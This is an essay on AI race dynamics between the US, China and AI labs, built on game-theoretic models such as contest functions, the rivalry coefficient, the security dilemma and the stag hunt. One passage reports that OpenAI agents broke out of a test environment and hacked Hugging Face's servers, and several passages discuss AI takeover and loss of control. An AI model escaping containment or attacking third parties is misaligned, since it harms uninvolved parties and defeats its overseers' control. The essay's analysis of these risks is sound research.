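# Competition for power among states and firms, and what it does to the safety of advanced AI

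## Who competes, for what, and the ideas needed to describe it

Competition for power is rivalry over the means of getting one's way, such as money, arms, territory, technology and the right to set rules. States compete with other states and companies with other companies, and economists and political scientists have studied both for decades, mostly through arms races, patent races and lobbying. Advanced AI is now one of the main things they compete for. The leading developers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human cognitive work. Superintelligence would surpass AGI by being far better than humans at nearly all of that work.

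Many of the people who lead this effort think it could end in catastrophe, yet they keep building fast. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two essays. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes one of them, which gave figures on the use of AI to build better AI. OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked, and the company hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the other essay, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that he feared "no one is prepared for the consequences" if machine intelligence kept rising so quickly.

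Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" and argues for slowing down. But he also calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

People inside the industry offer one explanation for this behaviour. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Someone can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still see little point in doing so while rivals do not. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Critics are less charitable. In *Who Should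 Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and blames a handful of companies that chase market share and investors' money with nobody to restrain them. The two accounts disagree about motives, but both attribute the behaviour mainly to incentives, which can be modelled.

### The competitors

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceX also train large models. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Most of the American leaders keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. The Chinese labs tend to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. This is partly in the labs' own interest. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers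 three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that open weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone.

Since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, the lag between them roughly indicates how far China's labs trail America's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

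Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of four months overall in May 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

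These numbers cover only released models, and a lab may have had a better one in-house for months. The two countries' best public models are months apart, and the leaders are closer still. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late October 2026, one widely used index scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Kimi at 55, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 53.

Governments also compete, though they build few frontier models themselves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) describes how the United States has used export controls and investment restrictions to keep critical technology from its rivals, and how China and the European Union have taken similar measures. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake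 War* (2026). Some smaller players matter because of what they make. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

### The prizes

Abraham and colleagues list what the first to reach AGI could plausibly gain: influence over standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. They also cite estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide for the economic value of AI. Anthropic, before it sold shares to the public, described a total addressable market of more than $30 trillion. That figure deserves some suspicion, because an addressable market is all the spending a product might conceivably compete for, and a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to define it broadly. But even a few per cent of that market would be worth competing for.

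Control over chips and standards differs from the other prizes because it also affects who can compete later. A country that controls the supply of chips can slow a rival's training runs, and a company whose formats and tools become the norm makes its competitors adapt to them. States want military advantage partly for defense. Amodei's case for staying ahead rests heavily on what an authoritarian state might do if it developed advanced AI first.

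The largest prize, if it exists, is a lead that nobody can overtake. The argument is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors, could produce one. If one lab is three months ahead of another and both work at the same speed, the lead stays at three months. But if the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research and the follower has nothing comparable, then after six months the leader has made twelve months' worth of progress and the follower six, so the lead has grown to nine months' worth of work. The argument is weakest in assuming that the follower has nothing comparable, because it may get a similar AI a few months later, perhaps by downloading it.

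So far the public record shows no such breakaway. Among the open-weight releases that Raschka tracked, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. These gaps are decent evidence that leads have been hard to keep. They are weaker evidence about the future, because Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dates the sharp acceleration only to about the summer of 2026, and any breakaway would probably begin with unreleased models.

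### What "safety" means here

Here, an AI development effort is unsafe to the extent that building or using the AI may cause a disaster that also harms those who did not cause it. This is narrower than the common use of "AI safety", which also covers problems such as biased hiring software and rude chatbots. Most scenarios for such a disaster fall into two groups, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC7 Los Angeles. In the first, people lose control of a highly capable system. In the second, a rogue state or other malicious user keeps control and does the damage on purpose.

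A mild case of the first kind has already happened. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over much of the internet.

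### Players, payoffs and the chance of winning

In game theory, the players are those who make the choices, a strategy is a player's plan, and a payoff is how good the result is for that player. Abraham and colleagues use two countries as players. Each chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that spends less effort on reducing risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The first mover receives a payoff A and the other a payoff B, which is above zero because the loser can still adopt the technology. If A is 10 and B is 2, a country with an even chance of being first expects 6. If accelerating raises that chance to 70%, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so it gains from accelerating as long as the extra danger lowers its expected payoff by less than 1.6.

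The choice of players is a modeling assumption. In the RAND model, governments direct the companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead model two profit-seeking firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The step from effort to a chance of winning, 70% in the example, needs a rule. Economists call it a contest success function. A common version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying in 1980, gives a competitor with effort *a*, facing a rival with effort *b*, this chance of winning:

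$$p=\frac{a^d}{a^d+b^d}$$

The exponent *d* is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. With *d* = 1 the contest is like a lottery, and each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With a higher *d*, the leader's chance is greater than its share of the effort. As *d* grows without limit, the contest becomes winner-take-all, and the slightest lead decides it. The leader's chances are as follows.

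| Efforts of leader and rival | Lottery (*d* = 1) | A lead helps (*d* = 4) | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 51% | 54% | 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 80 and 20 | 80% | over 99% | 100% |

So a 93-day lead can barely affect the outcome or almost decide it, depending on *d*. There is no agreed value of *d* for AI, and it probably differs from prize to prize. Several companies sell models of nearly equal quality at the same time, which looks more like the lottery column. People who expect self-improving AI to pull far ahead of its rivals are in effect predicting the last column.

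### Nash equilibrium

In the lottery, suppose the prize is worth 100 to each of two companies, and effort is money they do not get back. If both spend 10, each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 50 − 10 = 40. Either could then raise its spending to 20, win two times in three, and expect to gain about 47. Its rival has the same reason to spend more. The escalation ends when both spend 25 and expect to gain 25. At that point, a company that raised its spending to 30 would expect about 24.5, and one that cut it to 20 would expect about 24.4, so neither has a reason to change.

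A set of choices like this, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice, is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. Both companies would prefer to spend 10 each, but neither can bring that about alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of this problem.

Greater decisiveness (*d*) makes both companies spend more. In this example, each spends 25 × *d* in equilibrium, for any *d* up to 2. At *d* = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Above 2, no fixed pair of spending levels is an equilibrium, and each company does best to make its spending unpredictable.

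### Externality and hazard

Money spent on AI is not all wasted, since it also produces better models. But haste may raise the chance of a disaster, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Such harm is an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that the actor does not count. Suppose a company gains 10 by releasing a model a month early, at a 1% risk of a disaster in which the company would lose 200 and everyone else 5,000. The company's own expected loss is 2, so it gains on average by releasing early. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 52, which far exceeds the gain of 10.

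Rivals also impose such costs on each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. The firms take only those lost profits into account. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms gave any weight to society's losses, it would be easier to sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

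The last term is hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet happened. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 18%. Five years at 4% carry the same risk, because the risk depends on the hazard added up over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the most capable firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. The hazard is zero at or below the threshold.

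In an invented example, the leader is one unit above the threshold, the threshold rises by half a unit a year, and each unit of distance adds 4% a year to the hazard. If the leader stops advancing completely, safety research catches up in two years, and the chance of a disaster in that time is about 4%. If the leader keeps advancing by one unit a year, the chance over the same two years is about 11%, and the distance doubles. Stopping cuts the risk by almost two thirds, but it cannot remove the risk from capabilities the firm already has.

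## When competition for power is zero-sum

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. Whatever one side gains, the others lose, so no outcome is better than another for everyone. The simplest case is dividing something fixed. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of two states splitting a dollar, where every extra cent for one comes out of the other's share. Miller reads the 1993 agreement between China and India over their disputed border in the same way. The agreement confirmed the existing line, so China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed benefited both countries but did not change how they had divided the land. So a relationship can contain a zero-sum dispute without being zero-sum as a whole.

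Whether a competition is zero-sum doesn't depend on how fierce it is. A friendly game of chess is zero-sum because one player's win is the other's loss. The two companies in the earlier lottery example competed hard, but their game was not zero-sum, since both would have been better off if they had both spent less.

Winner-take-all describes only how competitors divide the prize, so a winner-take-all competition need not be zero-sum. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If the total is 100 whatever they do, the game is zero-sum. But if rushing brings a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the market, the expected total is 100 when both labs are careful and 90 when they rush. The labs then share an interest in being careful, even though only one of them can win.

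In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called games like this mixed-motive because the sides are rivals over some outcomes and share an interest in others. He thought most real conflicts were like this, including the nuclear standoff of the time. He took winning to mean doing well by one's own values, which did not require doing better than the adversary.

### Why power is closer to zero-sum than wealth

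Two rivals cannot both gain power over each other, because that power depends on how strong each is relative to the other. If two rival countries both double their armies, neither is any more able to defeat the other, and both have paid for the extra soldiers. Doubling both countries' harvests, by contrast, would leave both populations better fed.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe applies this distinction to AI, classing it as a general-purpose technology, which is useful in many activities, as electricity is. Such technologies make economies grow, and if the winners compensated the losers, AI could in principle leave every group and country better off, except in positional goods such as status, which not everyone can have more of.

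The line between power and wealth is not sharp. Two rivals can both gain power over third parties, as the United States and China would if AI made both much stronger than everyone else. Wealth also pays for armies, so a state that wants only to be safe and prosperous may still have to watch how rich its rival is getting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states try to preserve their relative power out of necessity, because no central authority protects them, and not from a desire to dominate. If AI can automate labor, much of a state's relative power may come to depend on AI.

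### The rivalry coefficient

A simple formula covers the range between caring only about one's own gains and caring only about being ahead:

$$U = \text{own capability} - \psi \times \text{rival's capability}$$

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call ψ (the Greek letter psi) the rivalry coefficient. At ψ = 0 a state does not care how its rival does. At ψ = 1 it cares only about the difference between them. (Models of AI races use a related quantity, enmity, which is how bad it is for one competitor that a rival, and not itself, succeeds safely.)

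Suppose a deal would add 10 to A's capability and 14 to B's. A gains 10 − 14ψ, so A accepts only if ψ is below 10/14, or about 0.71. B gains 14 − 10ψ, so B would accept at any ψ below 1.4.

| ψ | A's gain in utility | B's gain in utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

At ψ = 0.8, A refuses the deal, although it would make both sides stronger and the total is still positive. B can get A to accept by handing over 2, so that each side gets 12. Both sides would accept an equal split at any ψ below 1. This assumes that one side can transfer its gains to the other, as it can with money, chips or access to a model. Part of a military lead is much harder to hand over.

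At ψ = 1, no payment can make the deal benefit both sides. Their payoffs sum to zero however they divide the gains, so any benefit to one is an equal loss to the other. The game is strictly zero-sum, even though the deal creates 24 units of capability.

A player with ψ = 1 may also be indifferent to a catastrophe that ruins both sides, or even welcome it. If A and B both have 100, the difference between them is 0, and it is still 0 if a catastrophe leaves both with nothing, so neither minds. A player who was behind would welcome the catastrophe because it wipes out the rival's lead. Now suppose that A, level with B, can gain a lead of 10 by accelerating, at some risk of ruining both sides. A will accelerate whether the risk is 5% or 99%, because even a 1% chance of being ahead is better than being level.

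Concern for safety therefore has to come from valuing survival in itself. If A also counts its own destruction as a loss of 100, it accelerates only when the risk is below about 9%. No government is indifferent to its own destruction, so no real competition over AI is strictly zero-sum. But the 9% threshold depends on how much A values a lead compared with survival. If the lead were worth 50, A would accept a risk of up to 33%.

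Catalini and colleagues argue that rivalry of this kind pushes both sides into a dangerous race. In their model, work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) slows the growth of capabilities, so each side cuts it to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the model, but it depends surprisingly little on ψ. Their formula for security has no term for safety, so even a state with ψ = 0 would cut alignment to increase its own capability. The value of ψ affects whether the two sides would regret the result. If racing adds 1 to each side's capability, each gains 1 − ψ when both race and 0 when both hold back. By this measure, they would both prefer to hold back only if ψ were above 1. At lower values, the case for mutual restraint has to rest on the danger of the technology.

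### Do states care about relative gains?

International relations scholars debated this in the context of trade and arms in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco defended realism, the school that treats competition for security and power as the core of world politics. He argued that a state will turn down a profitable deal if its partner stands to gain more and could later convert the difference into military or bargaining power. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, gives Grieco's formula as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap.

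Rearranging this formula gives ψ = *k*/(1 + *k*). In the example, A refuses the deal if *k* is above 2.5. But ψ stays below 1 however large *k* is, so even Grieco's wary states are not playing a strictly zero-sum game and would still accept an equal split.

In one reply, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when there are more of them. With a third state, C, in the example, A might compare itself with the average of its rivals. If A and B make their deal and C gets nothing, A gains 10 while its rivals gain 7 on average. A now comes out ahead, so it accepts even if it cares only about relative gains. If A refuses, B may make a deal with C instead.

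Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, questioned where the concern for relative gains comes from. In Powell's model, states care only about their own wealth, but they may worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them in a war. Take an invented example in which A and B start with 20 each, and a deal would raise A to 30 and B to 34. Suppose B's lead would give it a 75% chance of winning a war for the combined 64. If war costs each side 4, B expects 0.75 × 64 − 4 = 44 from attacking, so it would attack. A would then expect only 12, less than it started with, so it refuses the deal. If war costs each side 20, B expects only 28 from attacking, less than the 34 it would already have, so it wouldn't attack, and A takes the deal. The states' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the cost of war differs. Miller takes Powell's lesson to be that scholars had mistaken the concern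 for relative gains for a cause, when it is an effect to be explained.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to worry about gaps. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

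Snidal's result is not very reassuring about AI, because two states are far ahead of the rest and relative gains matter most when there are only two states. Powell's result is more reassuring, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A war between them would do enormous damage to both, which should keep ψ low. ψ would rise if either state came to believe that AI could once again let it use force without suffering heavy losses.

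### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to dominate. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. Between the world wars, for example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

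Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is the balance of offense and defense, which covers both how much it costs to offset an opponent's spending and whether striking first gives an advantage. Suppose a state can offset each dollar of its rival's new arms with 50 cents of its own. If A spends an extra $100, B restores its security with $50, A responds with $25, and the responses shrink until the two have spent about $200 in total. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.20 instead, B responds with $120, A responds with $144, and the amounts keep growing.

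The other variable is whether states can tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a state that arms for attack reveals its intentions. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell offense from defense** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A security dilemma, but both sides can probably be secure |
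| **Others can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; arming for it gives warning | Doubly stable |

Beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts. In 1914, Europe's leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they rushed to mobilize. But trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had understood this, Jervis argues, they could have lived in the doubly stable world.

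Many scholars think "security dilemma" describes AI competition better than "arms race" does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that they tend to agree AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has broad uses and is not a specific weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, as saying that "security dilemma" is a much more accurate description.

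Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Dafoe notes that the peaceful and military uses of general-purpose technologies are often hard to separate, which makes arms control especially difficult. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or break into someone else's systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Some applications are easier to classify. A system that screens sewage for new viruses threatens nobody, although the model behind it might also be able to design a virus.

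Whether AI favors offense is much less clear. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it will help attackers invent biological weapons, or find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. Other analysts worry about a leak-proof missile defense. Jervis explains why such a defense would be dangerous. Deterrence works by leaving each side's cities exposed to retaliation, so a state that could protect its own cities would be free to threaten everyone else's. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

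If Fearon is right, AI belongs in the top right of the table, where rivals are nervous but can coexist; otherwise it belongs in the top left. Nobody can settle this by testing current systems, since the fears are about systems that don't exist yet. But as in 1914, a mistaken belief that offense has the advantage would be enough to make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### The race as a story that makes itself true

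If beliefs can create a race, talking about one may be dangerous. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made this point early in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), and separated the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argues that talk of an arms race misjudges the risks of AI and adds new ones.

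Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how this competition can reinforce itself. American labs and investors tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will hold a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. Chinese leaders can hear this too, and if they believe it, they have good reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop everyone by disrupting the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. American officials then see China racing, which confirms what the labs told them.

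Werner cites China's response to American chip controls as evidence. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. This shows escalation, but it is weak evidence about the effect of rhetoric alone, because China was responding to controls that would have hurt its industry however the United States justified them.

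Several critics add that the people who talk of a race often profit from it. For example, OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's prospects against China (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). This profit motive is a reason to check claims about a race carefully, but it does not make them false.

Not everyone agrees that there is a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who calls the US-China race for dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, and who thinks the real race to AGI is between American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it. Chinese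 labs are certainly competing, since their best model is only about three months behind. But a lab can want to sell good models without its government wanting to be first to superintelligence, and only the government's ambition would make this the contest that Werner's labs describe.

### Inventing first or adopting widely

Another objection accepts that states compete over AI but denies that being first is what matters. Dafoe observes that early versions of general-purpose technologies are often weak, and that their effects build up over several generations of improvement and use. Power goes to the countries that harness and deploy them. Scott similarly argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI development, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line, and that a first mover's advantage may not last.

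Suppose country A gets a technology one year before country B, but it spreads to 4% of A's firms each year and 6% of B's. Three years after A started, both have reached 12%, and from then on B is ahead. If AI works like this, a few months' lead in the laboratory brings little advantage and does not justify skipping safety tests, even if the competition remains just as hostile. A state with a high ψ would mind a rival's rapid adoption as much as a rival's invention, but it would have years to respond.

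Those who expect a decisive lead reply that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas AGI could do much of the equivalent work itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". At ten times the normal pace, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a one-year lead would equal ten years. Two and a half years of progress is not obviously enough to disarm a nuclear power, but ten years might be if the follower could not steal or copy what the leader had.

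A rival could probably steal some of the leader's technology. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They also point out that a rival who believes in a decisive lead may attack before the leader achieves one. In one war game about a race to superintelligence, the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looked like harmless research, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think such a gamble is most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

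They also question whether the winning state would keep the power it had won. A superintelligence that escaped human control might end up in charge, and then both states would have lost. A government that expects a decisive lead has to take this possibility more seriously if the lead requires more capable AI.

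## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two rivals can both fear losing control of a superintelligence and still both build one. Whether they could both refrain depends on how each ranks four outcomes: neither builds one, both do, only it does, or only its rival does. People who call the AI race unstoppable usually assume the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. Several papers since late 2024 argue that the danger of losing control makes the race a stag hunt, in which restraint can last as long as each side trusts the other.

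### The two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit if the other won't.

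*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher who writes as ikaxas, finds both games in nuclear strategy. Deciding whether to build a bomb is a prisoner's dilemma if a bomb costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from a rival that doesn't have one. Once both countries have bombs, deciding whether to use them is a stag hunt. Either country can retaliate after an attack, but striking first weakens the other's retaliation.

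| Payoff to one country | Building bombs | Using them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goes ahead | 0 | 0 |
| It goes ahead alone | 1 | −2 |
| Both go ahead | −1 | −4 |
| Only its rival goes ahead | −2 | −5 |

The decision to build a bomb is a prisoner's dilemma. Building leaves a country better off by 1 than not building, whatever its rival does, so both build and each ends up with a payoff of −1. The decision to use the bomb is a stag hunt, because striking makes sense only if a country expects an attack. That game has two Nash equilibria, one in which neither country strikes and one in which both do.

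In chicken, each player's worst outcome is that both go ahead, so each wants to go ahead only if the other gives way. In deadlock, each player prefers both going ahead to both refraining, so neither would gain from an agreement to refrain.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for all sides to build AI, so we can't tell which game companies and countries are in just from the fact that they are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI developers are clearly moving fast, but doubts that this serves even their selfish interests.

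### Where the line falls

Let winning the race be worth *W*, losing it −*W*, and a disaster −*D* to both sides. Whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it with probability *p*. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first superintelligence stops any later one, so only the winner's loss of control matters. The last two columns use *W* = 10 and *D* = 90.

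| Outcome for one side | Expected payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −*pD* | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −14 | −26 |

If the rival builds, building is better at any *p* below 100%. The danger is there anyway, and waiting only gives up the chance of winning. If the rival waits, building is better only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means

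$$p<\frac{W}{W+D}$$

Below this line, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side prefers to wait if the other does too, so the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the line is at 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, which ikaxas finds plausible, the line is at 1%.

The post responds to writer Hunter Ash's claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". Under the formula, the threshold is 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Some leaders may see it that way. One commenter points out that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to cure aging has a very large personal stake in getting it soon.

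How bad it would be to lose does not affect the line, which depends only on what a side does when its rival waits and it therefore cannot lose. But if losing is less bad than winning is good, deadlock becomes possible, meaning that both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint. If the loser lost nothing and *W* and *D* stayed the same, this would happen at any *p* below about 5%.

The derivation has only two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are more firms and the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

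### How much trust restraint needs

Above the line, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause. But a side that doubts its rival may still build. Waiting is the better bet only if the chance that the rival also waits is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*/*pD*. For *D* = 9*W*, this gives:

| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Trust needed before waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
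| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

A side with no idea what its rival will do might assume a 50% chance that the rival waits. Waiting is then better only if *p* is above 2*W*/(2*W* + *D*), or about 18%. If *p* is between 10% and 18%, a pause could last once both sides relied on it, but two sides that can't predict each other would probably never start one.

A greater fear of losing doesn't stop the game from being a stag hunt, but it makes cooperation much harder. Suppose a government thinks defeat would be as bad as a disaster, so that losing has a payoff of −9*W*. At *p* = 20%, it would need to be 80% sure that its rival will wait before waiting itself, up from 44%.

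*The Manhattan Trap* has a similar example, in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese domination no better than extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

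Katzke and Futerman conclude that such an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than 11% sure its rival will do the same. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did, so trust wouldn't matter.) But the 11% depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a race. With the less extreme payoffs above, an inspection system that left a state only 40% sure would fail at *p* = 20%.

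### Slowing down instead of stopping

So far restraint has meant that nobody builds anything. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, AGI arrives in any case, so restraint means only not accelerating. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost *c*. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

where *A* and *B* are the payoffs to the first and second country and *x* is a careful country's chance of beating a hurried one. In the earlier example, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 30%, the left side is 1.6. If *c* is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 6.6, more than the 6 from mutual caution, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it expects only 4.6, and the game is a stag hunt. Either way, a country whose rival accelerates should do the same, since it will bear the cost regardless.

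They also model the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each and smaller returns from ordinary AI until then. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development pays well in the meantime. The second condition looks doubtful. Suppose accelerating alone earns 0.1 more per round than mutual caution, perhaps by attracting customers, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If each country sticks to one path throughout, caution is stable only if *c* exceeds 2.5, rather than 1.6. Countries that can detect and punish acceleration can sustain restraint more easily. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep reacting to each other, low risk leads only to racing, high risk leads only to pacing, and either is possible at intermediate risk.

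A lead changes the calculation too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control, or pause to make their AI safe, with no such chance. A state that pauses can still win. Between equals, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a disaster costs *C*. Their formulas then give three ranges:

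- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

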